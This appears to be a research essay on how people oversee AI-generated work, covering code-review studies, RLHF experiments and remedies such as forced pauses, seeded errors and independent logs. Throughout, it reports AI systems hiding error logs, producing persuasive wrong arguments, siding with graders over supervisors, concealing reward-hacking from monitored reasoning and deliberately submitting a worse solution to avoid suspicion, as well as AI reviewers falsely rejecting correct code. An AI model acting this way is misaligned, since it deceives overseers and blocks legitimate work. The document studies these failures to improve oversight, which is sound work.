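Reviewers may read code differently when they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) with 32 software practitioners, who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code, but in two of the files the researchers labeled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the label, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how people read it.

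An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. The label made people look longer, especially at complicated code. They looked at one 25-line passage for about 15 seconds (60%) longer, but the difference was negligible on very short passages. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading, but the jumps stayed the same length, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people reviewed the labeled code for longer but no more thoroughly, even though many said they had been more thorough.

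That conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who read a difficult passage twice at their normal pace would produce the same pattern, and might find a fault on the second reading. The label could also have held people's attention because it gave them a prompt to compare with the code, rather than because it made them distrustful. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review.

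Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. For *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), Al Madi had 21 students program a Minesweeper game, partly with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, and partly with a human partner. Eye-tracking data from 15 of them showed an average of 585 milliseconds spent on each word or symbol with Copilot, compared with 696 when they were typing with a human partner and 664 when they were watching. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

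However, the students tended to produce more code with Copilot in the same amount of time, which alone would leave less time for each symbol. They were also trying to finish a program, whereas the practitioners were looking for problems in one. Both results can therefore be true, since people may skim AI suggestions while they write but slow down when a reviewing task draws their attention to an AI label. A developer who spends the day approving an agent's changes may be closer to the students' situation. An hour in a laboratory is also too short to show whether the extra attention would last.

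Reviewers who spend longer looking at a change are also not necessarily looking at the code. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had produced the change. That would be a sensible way to check code quickly, unless the tests contained the same mistake as the code.

Neither eye-tracking study measured whether people found faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not record how many the participants caught, so the extra 15 seconds may have made no difference.

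### Review assistants in companies

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a GPT-4 review bot available to 238 practitioners at the appliance maker Beko, and analyzed its use in three projects. Developers labeled 73.8% of 1,408 bot comments on their changes as resolved, meaning that they had followed the suggestion. By contrast, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which roughly 60–70% of AI comments stayed unresolved.

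Beko's rules may explain part of the gap. Authors had to label the comments before they could merge a change, and "resolved" was a convenient choice. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have used it for suggestions they had not followed. The share labeled "resolved" also varied from 55% in one project to 90% in another. Even an accurate count would measure how authors responded to the bot, not whether reviewers noticed what it had missed.

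One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The number of human comments is only a weak test of this. Across the three projects, it fell from 0.31 to 0.28 per change after the bot was introduced, which could be chance. In one project it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. In another it fell from 0.37 to 0.08, and the average time to close a change halved to about three hours. Reviewers in that project may have left the work to the bot, or the bot may have caught the problems they used to point out. The study had no comparison group, so it also can't rule out that the project itself changed.

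Across all three projects, the average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Dealing with the assistant's comments took time, as it did in the experiment with 29 developers.

An assistant can comment first or wait for the reviewer's questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared these designs at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten developers each reviewed two real changes. For one, the assistant opened with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it waited for questions, partly because the researchers knew from Tufano's experiment that highlighting some lines can draw reviewers' attention away from others.

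Developers generally preferred the version in which the AI commented first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code, though some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code. The general preference makes sense because a summary saves the most effort when the reviewer knows the least, but that reviewer is also the least able to notice what the summary left out. One participant who saw the AI's suggestions first said, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else", but the study did not measure whether participants missed anything.

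Review assistants have since become routine in some companies. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. Most respondents (78%) said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made it worse. But AI use was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes, and 47% of respondents said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it had become less common.

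These are developers' own impressions, and people who miss a fault don't know that their review was poor. The survey does suggest that reviewers are handing some responsibility to AI. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted toward broader questions, such as whether the design was right, and some interviewees were comfortable with this because they trusted AI to fix smaller defects. If the AI misses one, a reviewer thinking about the design may never read the line that contains it. One interviewee described a change, written with AI, that fixed the intended problem but damaged the email view for nearly everyone. The team noticed the damage only after merging the change.

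### When the assistant rejects correct code

AI reviewers also object to correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. They had to give a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix for any code they rejected.

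On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct solutions (36%) when it gave only a verdict and 451 (88%) when it also had to explain and repair. The longer instructions reduced the number of faulty solutions it accepted from 19 to almost none, but added 267 false rejections. Across the five models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections were that the logic was wrong, often with no example that anyone could test. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement.

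Asking for an explanation had the opposite effect on Mistral Small 3.1, reducing its false rejections on all three sets of tasks. The five models are older than those in the October 2026 benchmark, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since a short task description can be read in more than one way.

False rejections do more harm when faults are rare. Half of the solutions in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, a rejection would be right about 23% of the time under the verdict-only instruction and 11% under the longest one. A reviewer who accepts an unnecessary repair makes a commission error and may break working code. Checking each rejection would avoid this, but a WirelessCar engineer said of automated checks that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them", and reviewers who find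 that most rejections are wrong may also stop checking.

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented ones. The human reviewers therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

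### Serious faults that the assistant misses

A better assistant can make up for less attentive reviewers. Suppose the assistant flags a share *a* of the faults, reviewers accept all of its correct comments, and they find a share *h* of the faults it didn't flag. Together they catch

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

With the rough figures from the 2024 experiment, 42% for *a* and 14% for *h*, the team catches about 50% of faults. If *a* rises to the 72% of the recent benchmark and *h* stays the same, the team catches about 76%, although its reviewers still overlook 86% of the faults that the assistant misses.

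Nobody seems to have measured *h* for serious faults and current tools. It may be higher than 14%, because reviewers who know that a tool handles routine mistakes could concentrate on the kinds it tends to miss. But a tool that is usually right also gives people less reason to search, and the faults that remain are harder to find, so *h* may instead be lower. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-generated changes.

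One such study would give reviewers changes in which a current assistant had missed a serious fault, and show the assistant's comments to a randomly chosen half of them. The difference between the two halves in how many reviewers found the fault would measure how much the comments drew attention away from it. Suitable changes already exist, since the best agent in the October 2026 benchmark missed the known bug in its first five comments on about 280 of the 1,000 open-source changes.

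## Training that rewards convincing the evaluator

Developers often use RLHF to train the models that write work reports, review comments and explanations. Evaluators can score only what they see, so training reinforces any way of presenting work that raises scores, whether or not it makes the work better.

The reassuring closing sentence mentioned earlier can spread quickly this way. Suppose a model starts by adding the sentence to half of its reports, regardless of how good the work is. Evaluators approve 60% of the reports with the sentence and 50% of those without it. In a simplified form of training, each round scales the frequency of each kind of report in proportion to its approval rate, so the ratio of reports with the sentence to those without it grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, 86% of reports end with the sentence, and after twenty, 97% do. The approval rate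 has risen from 55% to almost 60%, but the work is no better. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, or even representing the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Human scores are expensive, so developers usually train the main model on scores predicted by a second model, called a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the score it earns in training. The main model can learn to produce outputs that score highly in training but that any person would reject. It misleads people only if the reward model misses the same errors they do, which is likely when the reward model was trained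 on their ratings.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did. Each run of the system has a true value *G*. The evaluator sees a log, considers which runs could have produced it, and assigns the run an apparent value *G*obs, which is the average value of those possible runs weighted by how likely each one seems. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls below *G*. Each error is zero when there is no gap in that direction.

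A policy is a system's way of choosing actions. Averaged over the runs that a policy produces, the true value is *J* and the apparent value is *J*obs. Standard RLHF favors the policy with the highest *J*obs. Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that has the highest *J*, and define two faults:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher *J*obs. It looks better than it is, and this helps its score.
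- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower *J*. It gives the evaluator a more accurate impression, but at the expense of the work.

They prove that if RLHF favors a policy that isn't truly best, and doesn't favor the best one, the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. For any policy, *J*obs minus *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The favored policy has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the best one, so this difference is larger for the favored policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must be lower, which is overjustification.

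In one example, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver, then tries to install a second program that needs it. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures and subtracts another point for each one. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried the second installation.

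| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install both, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Install only the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A visible failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but its silent log could also come from an agent that stopped after the driver, which earns 1 point, so the evaluator gives it the average, −2. Hiding errors therefore earns the highest score, although it is worse for the user. With these payoffs, training would favor showing errors only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

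More suspicion doesn't always help. In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python, which earns 1 point, and then tries to install a package called NumPy, which adds 5 points if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails. The installation again works half the time. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if the installation fails. The agent can produce a detailed log that also confirms success, but the user finds it a nuisance and subtracts a point. The table shows how the options look to an evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy and thinks it 10% or 90% likely that the agent installed it successfully.

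| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install both, default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install both, detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install only Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Training with a distrustful evaluator favors the detailed log, which is overjustification. If the evaluator is trusting, training instead favors skipping NumPy and letting the evaluator assume that the installation worked, which is deceptive inflation. Training does not favor the best policy at any level of trust, because a successful installation without a detailed log looks exactly like a skipped one, and skipping never risks a visible failure.

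These evaluators don't know which policy they are scoring. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between *J*obs and *J* would disappear if the evaluators knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but consider that unrealistic. They also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy, so even unlimited feedback would not have guaranteed finding it.

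All the evaluators were mathematical models, so the paper shows what training would reward if evaluators held certain beliefs. It doesn't show how often real evaluators hold them. Real evaluators also don't average over every history that could have produced a log, and Lang and colleagues expect actual problems to be at least as bad.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested real people with two tasks. In one, a small language model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF.

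The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of task. The other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

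Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could run the code and had ten minutes per program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task, paid more for correct judgments, and didn't tell the evaluators which version of the model had produced each output.

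| Change after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

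Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, because evaluators of the answers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540). Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The coding model's faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

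Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The objection to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the result came largely from faults in the training setup. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage. The main model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers,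 so training could improve little except how plausible the argument sounded.

They first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. Scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, and each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as scores rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but some other change also mattered.

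According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team said they limited the information on purpose, because human evaluators often lack information too. Wen cited earlier research in which human judges couldn't read the whole story as a precedent. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids for checking arguments, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restriction. This is a strong reply, because Wen's team presented their setup as ordinary practice, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

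The experiment still shows what training can do when an evaluator can't check the answer. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analyze, and training on its scores produced arguments that misled people who had the passage. Tasks where evaluators can't check much of the work may have a milder version of the same problem. But the increases in the table are probably too large to use as estimates for ordinary RLHF.

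Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more persuasive. Suppose acceptance of wrong answers had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while the number of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 out of every 100. Evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers instead of 24, but they would catch only 30% of the errors instead of 53%.

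Chandna and colleagues also found that the experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain the coding model to find out how much this mattered, so the programming result remains untested. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly models respond to it under standard training.

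### Later training stages and the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for what they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (here, the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also score well by habit, without representing how the grader scores it.

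Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' wishes behave identically. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want. They took checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

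| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Documents say grader rewards finishing | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents discussed honesty, which may have made either copy more honest, so the difference between the two copies matters more than either rate alone. At the later stage, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what the documents had taught it about the grader.

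The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents covered choices such as which quotation marks to use. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the model's response changed comparatively little over training. The increase was therefore mostly specific to the grader, not just a growing tendency to follow the documents. Training a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

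The experiment shows that a model can come to put its grader ahead of the people it is supposed to answer to. But the grader was software, the promise was part of a test, and no human overseer took part. The researchers measured what the model did, not whether anyone believed its account of its actions. A model might learn to track human ratings in the same way, since they are also a form of reward, but the study didn't test this. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

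Newer models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating makes an overseer's job easier, but it doesn't show how well people would recognize the cheating that remains.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

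Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended work) was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that wording related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the amount of such wording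 stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

Counting mentions of shortcuts would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 is about 46, compared with 11.2). Selection is enough to explain this, because solutions that took a shortcut lost points if they discussed it but could avoid the penalty if they didn't.

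The finding comes from one small training run that used an automated penalty and wasn't part of any released model. Google didn't test whether people reading the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts, and a person who also inspected the solutions might have found them. But the finding does show that a model's reasoning can become a worse guide to its behavior when training penalizes what the reasoning contains. Google cites this as a reason for not penalizing the content of its models' reasoning.

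Such penalties don't always backfire. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a monitor of agents' reasoning to the training reward made them more capable and better aligned, as long as the training pressure was low.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it either. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns an extra 10 points and the penalty is 30, training favors breaking it whenever the monitor catches fewer than a third of violations. The threshold depends on how the rewards compare in each case. Baum argues that training can then also favor reasoning that justifies the violation, even if nobody scores that reasoning, because it leads to actions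 that score well. A better monitor helps, but more training may also make the agent better at avoiding it. The argument is theoretical.

### Whether this is deception

Lang and colleagues call the first of their two faults deceptive, using Park and colleagues' definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. An agent that hides error messages because hiding them earned higher scores fits this definition, even if it has no concept of the person reading the log. Lang and colleagues note that other researchers, including Ward and colleagues, also require intent. Under that stricter definition, the agent misleads the evaluator but doesn't necessarily deceive them.

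Wen and colleagues use a different word, "sophistry", and call the kind they studied unintended, meaning that the developers didn't intend it. This leaves open whether the model did. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognizing faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model. This result can't settle the question of intent, because the RLHF-trained model may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, or the detector may not have worked on a different kind of model.

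Better evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes. A fixed habit, such as ending every report with reassurance, should stay the same whatever the model believes. The later o3 checkpoint's behavior changed a great deal. *Why do models task game* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose tendency to game tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. It concludes that this gaming is more than a crude rule of thumb.

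Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution. Its written reasoning was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If that is why it did so, this is deception even on the strict definition. But Højmark and colleagues warn that models' written reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to what they do, and one case is weak evidence of how common such behavior is.

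"Deception" in the strict sense therefore seems justified for some observed behavior, but not for everything that training on human approval produces. The models in the study by Wen and colleagues misled people, but nobody tested whether the models' arguments depended on their beliefs about who would read them. The o3 experiment tested for this, but it counted how often promises were broken, not how often anyone was misled.

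The distinction affects how far developers can trust a test of honesty. A habit will usually show up in a test, because the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a stated grader preference as a trap and chose what the test's designers would want to see. Partly for this reason, the researchers taught the models about the grader through training documents instead of stating its preference in the prompt.

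## Ways to keep the overseer's judgment independent

Only a model's developers can change what its training rewards. Overseers and their employers usually have to use the model as it is, but they can decide when people see its answer, what evidence they see with it, who else checks the work, and whether anyone tests the checkers. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly in short experiments. Nearly all of the measures take some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

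### A judgment before the AI's answer

To keep an AI's answer from anchoring people's judgment, designers can delay it, show it only when people click a button, or ask people to record their own answer first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Doctors use similar ones, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the three designs, others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer before seeing them. Those who answered first could then revise their answer.

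| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The pauses undid nearly half of the harm from bad advice. Overall accuracy stayed the same because people also seem to have made less use of good advice, although the last row is only a rough calculation from the other two. An overseer whose job is to catch errors would still be better off with the pause. The three kinds of pause did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer first works better than just waiting.

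Participants rated the designs with pauses as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to perform with it when the AI was wrong. A company that picks its review software by user satisfaction may therefore pick software that lets more errors through.

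Pauses don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The task may matter too. Looking longer at a photograph of a meal can help someone find the answer, but a patient's file doesn't show what the patient will do next year.

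The questions people consider during the pause also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, and asking both kinds seemed to add no benefit. Participants nonetheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

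The main drawback is time, as the title of a study of ophthalmologists' views on remedies for anchoring suggests: *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023). If overseers have to do the whole task to record a judgment, the AI saves them no time.

An easier option is to leave out the AI's recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it. This fits the Google DeepMind result on showing evidence without a verdict.

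### Warnings and training

Warnings take almost no effort to give, and they can work when the error is easy to see. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify pictures of invented tissue samples as having mostly dark or mostly light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and got ten wrong. On those ten, students made errors 13% of the time if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% of the time if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% of the time if they had read neither. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

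In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and mistaken cut such errors from about 30% to 17%. The warnings in the first experiment did not make students worse on the samples the AI got right. But in a third experiment, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than those who had both the AI and the warning.

The students who received no figures later estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3%, the closest of the three groups to the true rate of 16.7%, yet they followed its bad advice the most. Knowing roughly how often a system fails evidently isn't enough to keep people from following its bad advice. Perhaps the warning worked because it prompted students to look at the cells before they accepted the label.

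Checking what a system shows is less useful when the problem is something it left out. In Skitka's flight task, for example, the lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag).

Professional training may also make people more skeptical without making them more discerning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public, but they were no more willing to accept its correct answers. Training may not explain the gap, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

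### Seeded errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. Seeded errors, which are known faults placed among the real items, make faults less rare and show whether the overseer is catching them.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a T or an O among similar letters. Adding displays known to contain a target, and revealing each target afterwards, raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6% without increasing false alarms. In another version, the added displays contained only one of the two letters, and students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if the errors planted in the work an overseer reviews are all crashes,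 the overseer may get no better at noticing false claims.

Seeds also take time. The researchers added 50 seeded displays to every 150 real ones, and in two experiments students took 6–8% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

Airports already test baggage screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects stored images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require such a system.

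To estimate a catch rate, an organization needs enough seeded errors to rule out luck. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* independent seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a true rate of 80%, 100 seeded errors give 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points either way.

| Margin of error at a true rate of 80% | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
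| 10 points | 62 |
| 8 points | about 100 |
| 5 points | 246 |
| 4 points | 385 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeded errors. Comparing two displays takes even more. A test needs about 290 seeded errors for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

If one item in 50 is a seed, 100 seeds require 5,000 items, which could take one reviewer months. A team can pool its results, but the formula then understates the uncertainty, because some reviewers catch nearly all the seeds and others very few. With ten reviewers, ten seeds each, and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the margin of error grows from 8 points to about 11.

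The estimate may also be too optimistic. People are better at finding faults when faults are more common, so seeding can raise the catch rate during a test above the rate in ordinary work. Someone also has to make sure that no seeded fault reaches a live system, as Anthropic did by changing only the displayed command.

### Records the agent does not write

Seeded errors show whether overseers are catching faults, but they don't give overseers a better source of information than the agent's report. Logs and test output are a better source because they record failures whether or not the agent mentions them. FaithDetector, for example, relies on such records.

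A record is independent only if the agent can't shape it. An agent that suppresses error messages, as in the example by Lang and colleagues, changes the log as well as the report. The software that keeps the log should therefore run where the agent can't alter it. Test output can also mislead, even when it is genuine, if the test is too lenient. Someone other than the agent should choose the important tests, preferably before the agent starts work.

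Few overseers will read a whole log, but they could pick a claim from the AI's report at random and check it against the log. If one of a report's four claims is false, checking one at random finds it 25% of the time, and checking two finds it 50% of the time. Overseers who choose which claims to check may do worse, because they will tend to pick the ones that look doubtful and miss a false claim that looks convincing.

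Omissions are harder to find than false statements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in legal drafting, a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent it should have cited. The lawyer has to redo the research to find it. Omissions are somewhat easier to find in coding, because a short script can list every failed test in the log, including those the report leaves out. This check still misses problems that would have shown up only in tests nobody ran.

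Researchers do not seem to have measured how much people's decisions improve when they have the log as well as the report. The main argument for independent records is how often the reports are wrong.

### A second reviewer or a separate model

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 96%. Suppose instead that both are blind to the same 10% of errors but still miss the rest independently. Each must then catch eight-ninths of the rest to reach 80%, and together they catch about 89%. The share of errors that get through rises from 4% to 11%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't raise the catch rate above 90%.

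Human reviewers often share blind spots because they see the same misleading material. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which invented court decisions got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in its order. Studies of visual search disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. Becker and colleagues warn that a second searcher may be too expensive.

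Different models miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. In all seven cases that every reviewer missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Combining the reviews also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

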